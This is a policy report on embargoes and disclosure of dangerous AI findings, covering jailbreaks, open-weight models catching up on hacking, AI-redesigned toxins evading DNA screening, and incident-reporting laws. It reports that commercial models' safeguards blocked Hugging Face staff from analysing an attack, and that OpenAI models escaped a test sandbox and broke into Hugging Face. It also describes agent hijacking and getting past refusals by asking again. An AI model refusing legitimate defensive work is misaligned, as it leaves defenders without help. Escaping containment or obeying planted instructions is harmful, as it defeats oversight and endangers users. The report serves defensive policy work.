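A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anyone can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy. In AISI's hacking tests, the safeguards of two leading open-weight models were barely an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, assists with exploit development and blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models used for comparison.

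A jailbreak that works only on an open-weight model adds little to what attackers can already do, because they can remove the model's safeguards themselves. The finder can report it to the developer, who may use it when training the next version, and publish soon afterwards without the harmful answers. Withholding the prompt permanently makes sense only if the model's answers are dangerous and removing its safeguards is still harder than typing the prompt. If the prompt also works on hosted models, the withholding period for those models applies first.

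Some weaknesses endanger the people who run the model. In agent hijacking, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and a model working for the user obeys them. Users can protect themselves by switching models or limiting what the agent may do, so they need an early warning. Companies that host open-weight models for customers can add a filter for all of them at once, so the finder should tell these companies before publishing the method.

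An embargo does the most good before the weights come out. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed the weights by two weeks, during which it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but scored more than twice as high on exploitation benchmarks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, above Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

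Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their strongest hacking models. Two weeks gives partners time to look for flaws in their own systems, but most software maintainers need longer to fix what the partners find.

### Proteins that got past DNA screening

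The best-documented embargo on a biological finding lasted about two years. Companies that make DNA to order screen each order with software for known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether open-source AI tools could redesign a toxin so that the software would no longer detect it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how he and his colleague Bruce Wittmann generated thousands of variants of the toxin ricin on a computer. Two DNA suppliers checked the variants with their screening systems, which did not detect them.

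Nobody could withdraw the protein design tools, but the makers of the screening software could improve it. The researchers worked confidentially for ten months with suppliers, software makers and biosecurity organisations on test methods and patches. Their rule was to tell anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours. They published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, after the patches had been widely adopted. By then the screening software caught, on average, 97% of the redesigned proteins that computer models rated more likely to work.

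The paper itself could still have helped an attacker. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, some of whom urged full openness while others wanted restraint. The team published the findings but gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, which sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant it. Those approved sign a usage agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.

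Under the arrangement, IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the programme permanently. Few finders could afford that, which may be the main obstacle to copying the scheme.

In July 2026 Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested whether the patched tools still worked when an order contained only short pieces of a redesigned protein. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026) reports that two of the four tools reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but updated versions of both improved. Under US guidance, tools were to detect pieces of 200 nucleotides, with 50 recommended by October 2026.

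These results are reassuring about one way of evading the patch, but they don't show how many redesigned proteins still get through. The researchers tested only proteins that at least three of the four tools had already caught when screened whole. Several of the researchers work for companies that make or use the software. They expect the tools to fail if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, which current models largely can't do. They again placed the supplementary data with IBBIS.

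Microsoft required the protections to be in place and widely adopted before publication. It gave no figure for adoption, so an outsider can't check when the condition was met. A finder who uses the same approach could set a threshold in advance, such as a minimum share of orders that go through updated software.

### Bird flu in 2011 and GPT-2 in 2019

Two papers on H5N1 bird flu reported findings that had no custodian. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each showed that a few genetic changes let versions of the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

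The missing details were supposed to go privately to people who needed them, including flu laboratories that might watch for the same changes in wild viruses. But no international system existed for sharing them, and nobody could set one up quickly. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full, in May and June. Flu researchers had paused such experiments in January, and the pause lasted about a year.

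The defenders in this case were spread across so many countries that telling all of them privately would have been close to telling everyone. DNA screening was easier to handle because the team needed to involve only the companies that write and run the software.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, was an early attempt to embargo an AI model. In February 2019 the company described the model but released only a small version, because it worried about mass-produced fake reviews, comments and news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*). Before the full release, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version,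 partly to show that holding back the original was futile.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that people found the text convincing, that extremists could adapt the model to their purposes, and that its output was difficult to detect. It also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It is unclear from this whether the delay prevented misuse or there was little to prevent. The staged release gave OpenAI nine months to look for harm while it could still withhold the largest model.

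### Claude Mythos Preview: restricting the model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models, but withheld the model from the public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model.

Outside evidence supports the claim of a jump. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found the gain in discovering them less clear. AISI says the improvements in hacking ability in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both released that month, are among the largest it has seen.

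GPT-5.5 went on general sale on 23 April, so Anthropic's restriction gave the chosen defenders only a few weeks before anyone could buy a model that had made a comparable jump. OpenAI still controlled GPT-5.5's safeguards and could suspend accounts.

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class as Mythos Preview. By then, maintainers had patched only a small fraction of the software flaws that Anthropic had reported. But Anthropic ended the restriction because it was confident in its new safeguards, which the Amazon report tested within days.

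A finder who sets a condition should therefore be clear about what it measures. A condition such as "defenders have had access for two months" is easy to meet but is weak evidence of safety. Requiring maintainers to have fixed most of the severe flaws would have kept the model private much longer, perhaps indefinitely given how slowly patches were arriving.

### How long before open-weight models catch up

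Withholding a capability stops being useful once anyone can download a model that has it. Secrecy can therefore work at most until an open-weight model matches the closed one. Several groups have estimated the lag between the two releases.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
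| CAISI | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks of various skills | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

The CAISI figures come from comparing GLM-5.2's release month with the release months of the closed models that CAISI judged it to match. *How far behind are open models?* finds a longer lag on tests whose questions are private. Developers can train on public questions, intentionally or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to real ability. An estimate based on public benchmarks may therefore understate how long secrecy lasts.

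It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. AISI's range is down from 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the overall gap had grown slightly, from three months the previous October. The size of the gap depends heavily on which closed models came out just before the measurement.

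In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second result less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. Running costs won't delay attackers, since one long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either Claude model.

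In an October report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3, a model attackers can download, security fixes for Firefox that were already public in the source code but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This is much more direct evidence of what attackers can already do than the benchmark scores in the section on attackers and patching, and it supports Silvanovich's view that silence after a fix hides little. However, the report covers only one browser and doesn't show how many attackers do the same.

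The lag before open-weight models catch up starts when the closed model is released, not when the finder reports the capability. If someone discovers in August that a model released in February can do something dangerous, open-weight models may already have caught up, so the finder should first try the same task on the best of them. A developer that finds the capability before release has the whole lag plus the time until release.

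If the benefit of silence stays constant until an open-weight model arrives and then drops to zero, the finder should publish on the day the model arrives, however severe the finding. The benefit may instead fade gradually, because some attackers can't yet run or direct the new models well. If the extra harm from publication halves every five months, a finding with the ratio of 8 used in the earlier examples is worth withholding for 15 months, and one ten times as severe for about 32 months. The five-month figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real rate.

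Open-weight models could take longer than average to match a closed model that made an unusually large jump in ability. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, and AISI warns that its own results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, but on Epoch's broader index it was level with closed models from 6–7 months earlier. If open-weight models stay that far behind the closed-model trend, they would match Mythos Preview's exploit skills in about May or June 2027. They could do so much sooner if they repeat the jump.

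All of these estimates concern hacking or general ability. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of the lag for help with biological or chemical weapons, and AISI cautions against applying its result to other subjects.

### When publication helps the defenders

The main argument for publishing a finding that nobody can patch is that it lets other people prepare for the danger. Hospitals can rehearse, suppliers can tighten their checks, and legislators can write rules. Outsiders can also check a claim once they see the details, as Moussouris did with Amazon's paper on Fable 5.

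The first reason to withhold a finding is uplift, since a detailed account gives an attacker some of the knowledge they lack. Publication also can't be undone, whereas a finder who stays silent for six months can still publish. When the evidence is evenly balanced, that is a reason to wait, provided the finder later reconsiders whether to publish.

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to decide between these arguments. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. They also ask whether defenders already have the knowledge, how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread. Publication does the most harm when it reaches people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it.

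AI models probably increase the number of people who can use a dangerous finding, because they can explain a technical paper to someone who would not have understood it alone. A biologist publishing in 2012 could reasonably count on a paper's difficulty to limit who used it. Researchers can rely on that less now, which is a reason to withhold methods that a journal would once have printed.

The framework separates some common cases clearly:

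- A software flaw usually favours disclosure, since vendors can write a patch in weeks and send it to users over the internet.
- The DNA-screening flaw was similar once the software makers had a fix, although suppliers that don't screen their orders gain nothing from it.
- Knowledge of how to make a nuclear weapon favours attackers, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

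A working recipe for a chemical weapon resembles the third case. Defenders may need to know that a model can supply it and which ingredients to watch, but almost none of them need the recipe.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, more often than in computer security. Much AI misuse exploits social habits that people can't patch, such as recognising a colleague's voice on the phone. Detection tools often help less than their makers hope, because attackers can use them to filter out whatever the tools would catch. The paper dates from 2020 and its examples are mostly fake text and voices. For hacking skills, the balance between attackers and defenders is better than the paper suggests, since the same model can find and fix flaws. The paper also leaves out the non-security benefits of publishing, such as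 scientific progress.

The same disagreement runs through the debate on open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Clem Delangue, who heads the model-sharing company Hugging Face, used GLM-5.2 to help defend the company during a breach and believes that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, Delangue points to the existence of a solution and Papadatos to the difficulty of spreading it. The patching figures in this report support Papadatos's view for now.

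Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting Mythos matters little because open-weight models are progressing. Shevlane and Dafoe would not count part of this reasoning. They accept that attackers may discover something on their own, but think researchers should ignore the argument that somebody else will publish it soon and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, every developer could release its strongest model only because it expected a rival to do so.

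A finder doesn't control what Z.ai does, though, and once a model is available for download, attackers have access to it. The sensible compromise is to base a review date on the expected lag and publish early only if the open-weight model has been released. Four to seven months is also long enough for defenders to do useful work, so Uren's "moot" is too strong.

Publishing only that the capability exists often helps defenders and does little harm, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a warning is redundant if everybody already expects the danger. By late 2026 a network administrator learns very little from a statement that a new model is good at hacking. A useful notice specifies which task has become easier and what defenders should do differently, for example that attackers can now turn a public Firefox fix into an attack before the update ships.

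### Proposals for an early warning system

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a system for findings of this kind. Finders would send evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to working groups of agencies, giving them as much time as possible to respond before the information became public. The paper estimates that an office of 15 people with an annual budget of about $8 million could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year.

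One example involves an AI tool that designs viruses. Before its release, outside researchers discover that it can produce designs that DNA screening would miss. Since no one can patch that knowledge, the agencies confirm the result in a laboratory, ask the developer to check who its users are, and work with DNA companies on screening that doesn't depend on resemblance to known pathogens. Others use the same tool to speed up work on vaccines. The scenario assumes that many more groups could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months, so the agencies have roughly that long to do this work, even though no fix will end the embargo.

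Under the proposal, reports would include capability test results and planned safeguards but leave out the model's design and training methods, which a thief could use to build a rival model. Developers would also set up a channel for independent researchers and prepare response plans in advance for each kind of capability.

Governments and companies have adopted only parts of this. The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that its members had exchanged information, including collections of jailbreaks, under their 2025 agreement. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

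Thirty days is short compared with the ten months that the DNA-screening patches took. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the government doesn't plan to publish the rules, and the order makes the tests of hacking ability classified, so an independent finder can't tell whether the government already knows about a capability. The framework reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models so far, although a warning before release matters most for those models.

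### Choosing what ends the silence

The following proposal sets a condition for each kind of finding and adds a review date in case nobody meets the condition.

| Finding | Publish early | Withhold | What ends the silence | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that works only on open-weight models | The method, after a report to the developer | Harmful answers | Nothing | None |
| Weakness that attackers can use against people running an open-weight model | A warning and ways to reduce the risk | The method | Hosting companies have added filters and a safer version is out | Day 45 |
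| Dangerous capability of a closed model | The task that has become easier | Prompts and tools that bring it out | An open-weight model does the task equally well | Every 3 months |
| Gap in an outside safeguard, such as DNA screening | Nothing | Everything, then sensitive data through a custodian | An agreed share of suppliers have updated | Every 6 months |
| Weapon recipe or pathogen design | That the model can help, and how severe the help is | The content | Nothing, unless a custodian judges the risk gone | Every year |

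The three-month interval is shorter than the lowest estimate of the lag, so at least one review takes place before open-weight models are likely to catch up. At each review, someone other than the developer should repeat the task on the best open-weight model, and the finder should ask the defenders what they have finished and what they could do with more time. If the defenders have stopped working on the problem, waiting longer helps only attackers who already know about it.

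A condition for publication also gives anyone who prefers silence a reason never to meet it. Finders can guard against this by announcing at the start that they will publish a general account after two missed reviews, whatever the state of the defences. That default should never apply to the recipe or design. Most finders have no institution like IBBIS to hold such material and can't pay for one. Unless a specialist institution agrees to take the material, it is usually safest to record that the test took place and its severity score, and to delete the dangerous output.

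## Who is told during the embargo, and what ends it early

During the embargo, the finder has to tell the people who will do the work the embargo allows time for. The researchers who got redesigned toxins past DNA screening spent ten months working with suppliers and software makers before they published. Anyone who learns of a finding can help, but can also leak it. Some companies must also report to governments within hours or days. An embargo can end well before planned.

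### Telling people in stages

This proposed order starts with the people who can reduce the danger soonest, and each group receives only the details it can use.

| Who | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|
| The developer or vendor | The whole finding, including the method | Day 0 |
| Other developers whose products are affected | The method and the publication date | Day 0 |
| A government body, if the finding is severe | The task involved, the severity scores, the dates, and the prompt only if it will run its own tests | Within a day or two |
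| Selected defenders, such as hosting companies or chemical suppliers | What to block, change or watch for | As late as their own work allows |
| The public | A high-level account | The publication date |

A government should receive the finding in writing, along with the comparison against other models. US officials heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak in phone calls from company executives and acted before anyone had agreed on a rating. A government usually has no action to take on a minor finding, so telling it only adds another possible leak.

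Cavusoglu and co-authors also used their game-theory model to study flaws that affect several vendors, and found that a coordinator can't always get every vendor to release a patch. When one deadline works for all of them, the best one lies between the deadlines that would suit each vendor alone. A finder who also tells a slow developer therefore doesn't have to give everyone that developer's preferred deadline.

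The same model covers early warnings, in which selected users get private details before a patch exists. Cavusoglu and co-authors found that such a system doesn't always leave society better off. The warned users protect themselves, but if one of them leaks the details, everyone else is exposed. A vendor whose biggest customers are already safe also has less reason to hurry to release a patch. Early warnings work best when the people who get them protect many others, as a hosting company does when it adds a filter for all its customers.

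### What each extra insider costs

If each organisation on the list has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five organisations, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, and there seems to be no published estimate of the real figure. A mailing list that keeps records, as Openwall does, could estimate it by counting how many embargoes ended early and how many people knew about each.

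In the starting example in the section on patent terms, publishing on the day of the fix cost about $1.06 million more than waiting for the best date. An insider with a 1% chance of leaking on that day therefore adds up to about $10,600 in expected harm, and the finder should warn that insider only if the warning is likely to prevent more harm than that. A large hospital network might qualify, but a small business with nothing to change wouldn't.

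Leaks also become more likely the longer defenders know about a finding. If the risk is the same every day, a defender told three days before publication adds about a tenth of the risk of one told 30 days before. The finder should ask defenders how long they need to prepare, without saying what the problem is, and then tell them that far ahead of publication.

### Reporting deadlines set by law

Several laws require companies to report serious problems to the authorities, even during an embargo. The duty falls on the developer or vendor, not an independent finder, and none of these laws forces a company to publish a method of attack.

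| Law | What triggers it | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules in force since 11 September 2026 | Attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product sold in the EU | 24 hours | 72 hours after learning of the attacks, then 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Optional updates |
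| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Optional updates |

The European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities through an online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform went live in time for the deadline. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents by the same first two deadlines, with a final report a month after the second.

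Under the European Union's definition, a flaw is actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. According to the explanatory text, companies should not have to report flaws that people discover through good-faith testing. An embargoed software flaw that nobody has exploited therefore does not trigger the reporting deadline.

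The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attacks, from any source. *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, lists customer complaints and media reports as possible sources. A finder's email with evidence of attacks would presumably count too. That evidence belongs at the top of the email, with its date, and the finder should expect government agencies to know about the flaw within a day or so.

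The Act also requires something close to a public notice. A manufacturer must tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about an exploited flaw and any steps they can take to protect themselves. If the manufacturer is too slow, the CSIRTs may tell users instead. The notice can leave out how the flaw is exploited.

The rules suit hosted AI models less well. They cover "products with digital elements", and lawyers may disagree about whether that includes a model available only through a website. Even if it does, a criminal who jailbreaks a model from an ordinary account hasn't clearly broken into anyone's system. A jailbreak that a tester reports in good faith should fall outside the reporting duty either way.

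Normally, the first CSIRT passes each report on to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lists the grounds for holding a report back. The CSIRT must first judge that the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits, and that handling restrictions can't reduce them enough. One such restriction is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels for how far a recipient may pass information on. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

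- The manufacturer expects to release a fix or workaround within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough for someone to build an attack, particularly one that needs little skill.
- A partial report would be enough for the other teams to protect people.
- The CSIRT is acting as an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure.

It may also withhold a report from a team that has been hacked or can't keep secrets. Finders can apply nearly the same test to anyone on their own list. If a recipient could protect people with a partial notice, the finder should send only that. If a fix is two days away, the notice can usually wait for it.

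### When a finding counts under the state laws

California's SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack) requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition of such an incident, on FindLaw, covers four cases, three of which involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death, injury or property damage; a loss of control that kills or injures someone; and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

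A jailbreak or capability finding does not meet any of these by itself. If a tester gets complete instructions for a chemical weapon out of a model, the developer has nothing to report under this definition until someone uses the instructions and does harm. That harm would presumably have to reach the scale the law calls catastrophic, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

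The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form, provided the public source is not an AI model. The capability gain test in Anthropic's severity scale is similar but has a less strict baseline. Under the definition, a developer could not dismiss a weapons finding by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer. A rubric for rating chemical and biological jailbreaks could usefully adopt the same rule.

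The trigger in California's AI law is narrow. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes this kind of evaluation and covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. California officials agreed that the breach did not trigger it, according to Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway and later asked the state to strengthen the law, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

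New York's law has a shorter deadline, 72 hours, but much the same trigger. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* gives a single definition of a critical safety incident for California, New York and Illinois, which has passed a similar law. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*, the 72 hours begin when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, so a developer can't delay the report by prolonging its investigation.

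Large developers will also have to send New York State a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model might have to include it, even if nobody has been hurt. California has a confidential channel for the same kind of summary.

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. A company can meet all its duties while the public learns nothing about a particular incident. Members of the public can also send in reports, but the agencies don't have to review them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

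The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also sets periods for reporting serious incidents. Developers that don't sign it, such as Meta, have to show by other means that they comply with the law, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A jailbreak that has harmed nobody is unlikely to count as a serious incident, but a developer should check both this and the reporting periods in the current text of the code. The US state deadlines may not last. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would override the incident-reporting rules in all three states.

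### Channels for reaching several parties at once

No one is legally required to pass an ordinary jailbreak report to everyone who needs it, so the finder has to use voluntary channels. Developers in the Frontier Model Forum can share findings under their 2025 agreement, but an independent finder isn't a party to it and has to ask a member to pass the report on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish figures on how much members use the agreement. Without those figures, a finder who reports a jailbreak to one member can't tell whether the others will hear of it.

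An independent finder can also report through CERT/CC. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project early-stage and note that it depends on AI companies choosing to take part. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after a report, so a finder should ask at the start whether that limit applies to a jailbreak and which details CERT/CC would publish.

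Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like a dedicated clearinghouse. It would check who submitters are, grade each jailbreak against a common rubric, and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish and pay them a bounty funded by the developers. It would also publish statistics for each model, including how long repairs take, which would provide much of the missing evidence on whether deadlines work for jailbreaks.

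A clearinghouse would save the finder a lot of work, but it wouldn't reduce the number of organisations that know. It would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, making it a target for theft. Central grading can also be inconsistent. *Policy Pulse* reports that when US government auditors tested severity scoring at the national database of software flaws, independent evaluators gave consistent scores only 12% of the time.

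CNAS would have two US agencies, the AI testing centre CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants and test it on other companies' models to find out who else needs to know. It also wants the response to match the severity, ranging from a simple patch, to restricting the model to users with verified identities, to shutting off public access. If the jailbreak helps more people carry out cyberattacks, the government could use the warning to strengthen likely targets.

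The main weakness of the CNAS plan is that the agencies would authorise publication, but it sets no deadline for their decision. An intelligence agency may also want to keep a useful flaw to itself, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. CAISI lost its third director in six months in July 2026. The White House also left it out of Gold Eagle, the AI-safety coordination body launched that month, according to *Policy Pulse*. If the government sets up such a process, finders should ask for a date after which they may publish a high-level account without permission.

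Until a clearinghouse exists, a finder can keep a dated log of who received which details and use it to narrow down the source of a leak. Giving each recipient a slightly different version of the report makes the source easier to identify.

### When the embargo ends before its date

The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that Project Zero reported in June 2017, was due to end on 9 January 2018. Operating systems needed deep changes to protect against Meltdown, and Linux developers make their changes in public. Outsiders saw a large, hurried change to the way the kernel handles memory and began to work out what it was for. After press reports on 2 January, Google and the other researchers published on 3 January, six days early. Companies that had scheduled their updates for the 9th had to bring them forward.

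Any open-source project that fixes a flaw in public risks revealing it. Hosted models are less exposed, because outsiders can't compare the old and new versions of a classifier. Attackers who already use a jailbreak will notice when it stops working, but everyone else learns very little from the fix.

**Active exploitation** can end an embargo early because the victims never agreed to it. Hugging Face published its account of the July break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had every reason to warn others, and it didn't yet know there was a developer to wait for. Many software policies cut the deadline to 7 days once attacks begin, but a victim can publish within an hour.

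The Hugging Face case also shows why a warning to defenders may not be enough. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with several commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so they turned to an open-weight model. A developer that warns selected defenders about a flaw should check that its own safeguards will let them investigate it.

A developer may learn of a rediscovery when someone else reports the same finding. If the second finder is willing to wait, the two finders can agree on one publication date and share the credit, but that date should usually be earlier than the original one. Suppose the second report arrives 20 days after the first. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that new finders turn up about every 20 days. At that rate, the chance of a third within the next 40 days is about 86%, and that person may not act in good faith.

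A new method of attack can be a reason to end many embargoes early. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that 1,700 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak of its defences. The next month AISI developed an automated way to search for jailbreaks of models that run on a developer's servers, and in April it needed six hours to find a universal one for GPT-5.5. The models and defences differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a finder who estimated in January that others would need months to discover a trick should have revised the estimate by the spring.

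Leaks are harder to judge because a leak and an independent discovery can look the same to outsiders. On 18 June 2026 a security firm, Paradigm Shift Technology, published a way to exploit a flaw that Apple can't patch in the startup code of some older iPhone chips. Magnet Forensics, which makes tools for extracting evidence from devices, sued in July. Magnet said the work came from a secret capability that a former contractor had seen, while Paradigm Shift says it did the research independently. A judge found that Magnet was likely to win and ordered the article and code taken down by 23 July.

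By then the material had been online for five weeks and anyone who had copied it could keep using it, so the order did little to protect phone owners. It still matters to finders, because the legal protection that disclosure programmes offer covers anti-hacking laws but not trade-secret or contract claims. Anyone who found a flaw while under contract should get written permission before setting a publication date.

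Finders also end embargoes themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who published six Microsoft flaws in 2026 as an example of what happens when vendors make legal threats or break promises. A company can prevent most of these early disclosures with little effort by answering the report, giving a date for the next update and keeping to it. Finders can help by saying in their first message what would make them publish early.

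### What to publish on that day

The finder should draft a short notice at the start of the embargo, leaving blanks for the date and the reason, because there may be only an hour to send it if the embargo ends early. What the notice should say depends on why the embargo ended.

| What happened | What to publish | What to keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using the method | The product, the signs of an attack and ways to reduce the risk | Prompts and attack code |
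| Someone else reported it privately | Nothing yet, but agree on an earlier date | Everything |
| A few outsiders have the details | Nothing yet, but warn the developer and other insiders, and bring the date forward | Everything |
| The details are public | The high-level account, and whether a fix exists | Anything that hasn't come out |
| A public fix gives the flaw away | The severity, and a request to install the fix now | Attack code, for up to a few weeks |
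| The finder has lost patience | A limited advisory | The method |

Before sending the notice, the finder should tell everyone on the list, even if that gives them only an hour's warning. If the company disagrees with the decision, the notice can briefly say so. A finder who discovers attacks before a fix exists should normally publish the protective advice right away, because it tells attackers little they don't already know. Publishing the method as well makes sense only if attacks are already happening at more than about 40% of the rate that publication would cause, the threshold implied by the earlier study of vendors' patch releases.

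Correcting a press report that gets the details wrong can reveal the right ones, so the finder usually only needs to say which product is affected and what users should do. If a weapon recipe leaks, the finder shouldn't confirm that it works. Someone who has collected ten recipes from the internet may not know which one to trust, and would find out if the person who tested the model confirmed one. The finder can report the leak privately to the developer and a government body, and ask the sites that host the recipe to remove it.

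## Four findings taken through the procedure

The four findings below are invented. A number marked "measured" comes from published data on real cases, and one marked "assumed" is a guess made for the example. Most of the numbers are assumed.

- Narrow jailbreak: a tester rewords a refused request and gets one hosted model to write working attacks on one common type of website flaw.
- Universal jailbreak: a method that took an experienced tester 150 hours to find gets three developers' hosted models to do many kinds of hacking work, including long tasks that they carry out as agents.
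- Software flaw: an AI model finds a bug in an open-source server program that lets an attacker take over the machine without logging in.
- Biology finding: in a controlled trial, people with basic scientific training plan the production of a known pathogen much better with a certain open-weight model than with a search engine alone.

### Severity scores

| Axis (all scores assumed) | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak | Biology finding |
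|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Breadth | 1 | 4 | 2 |
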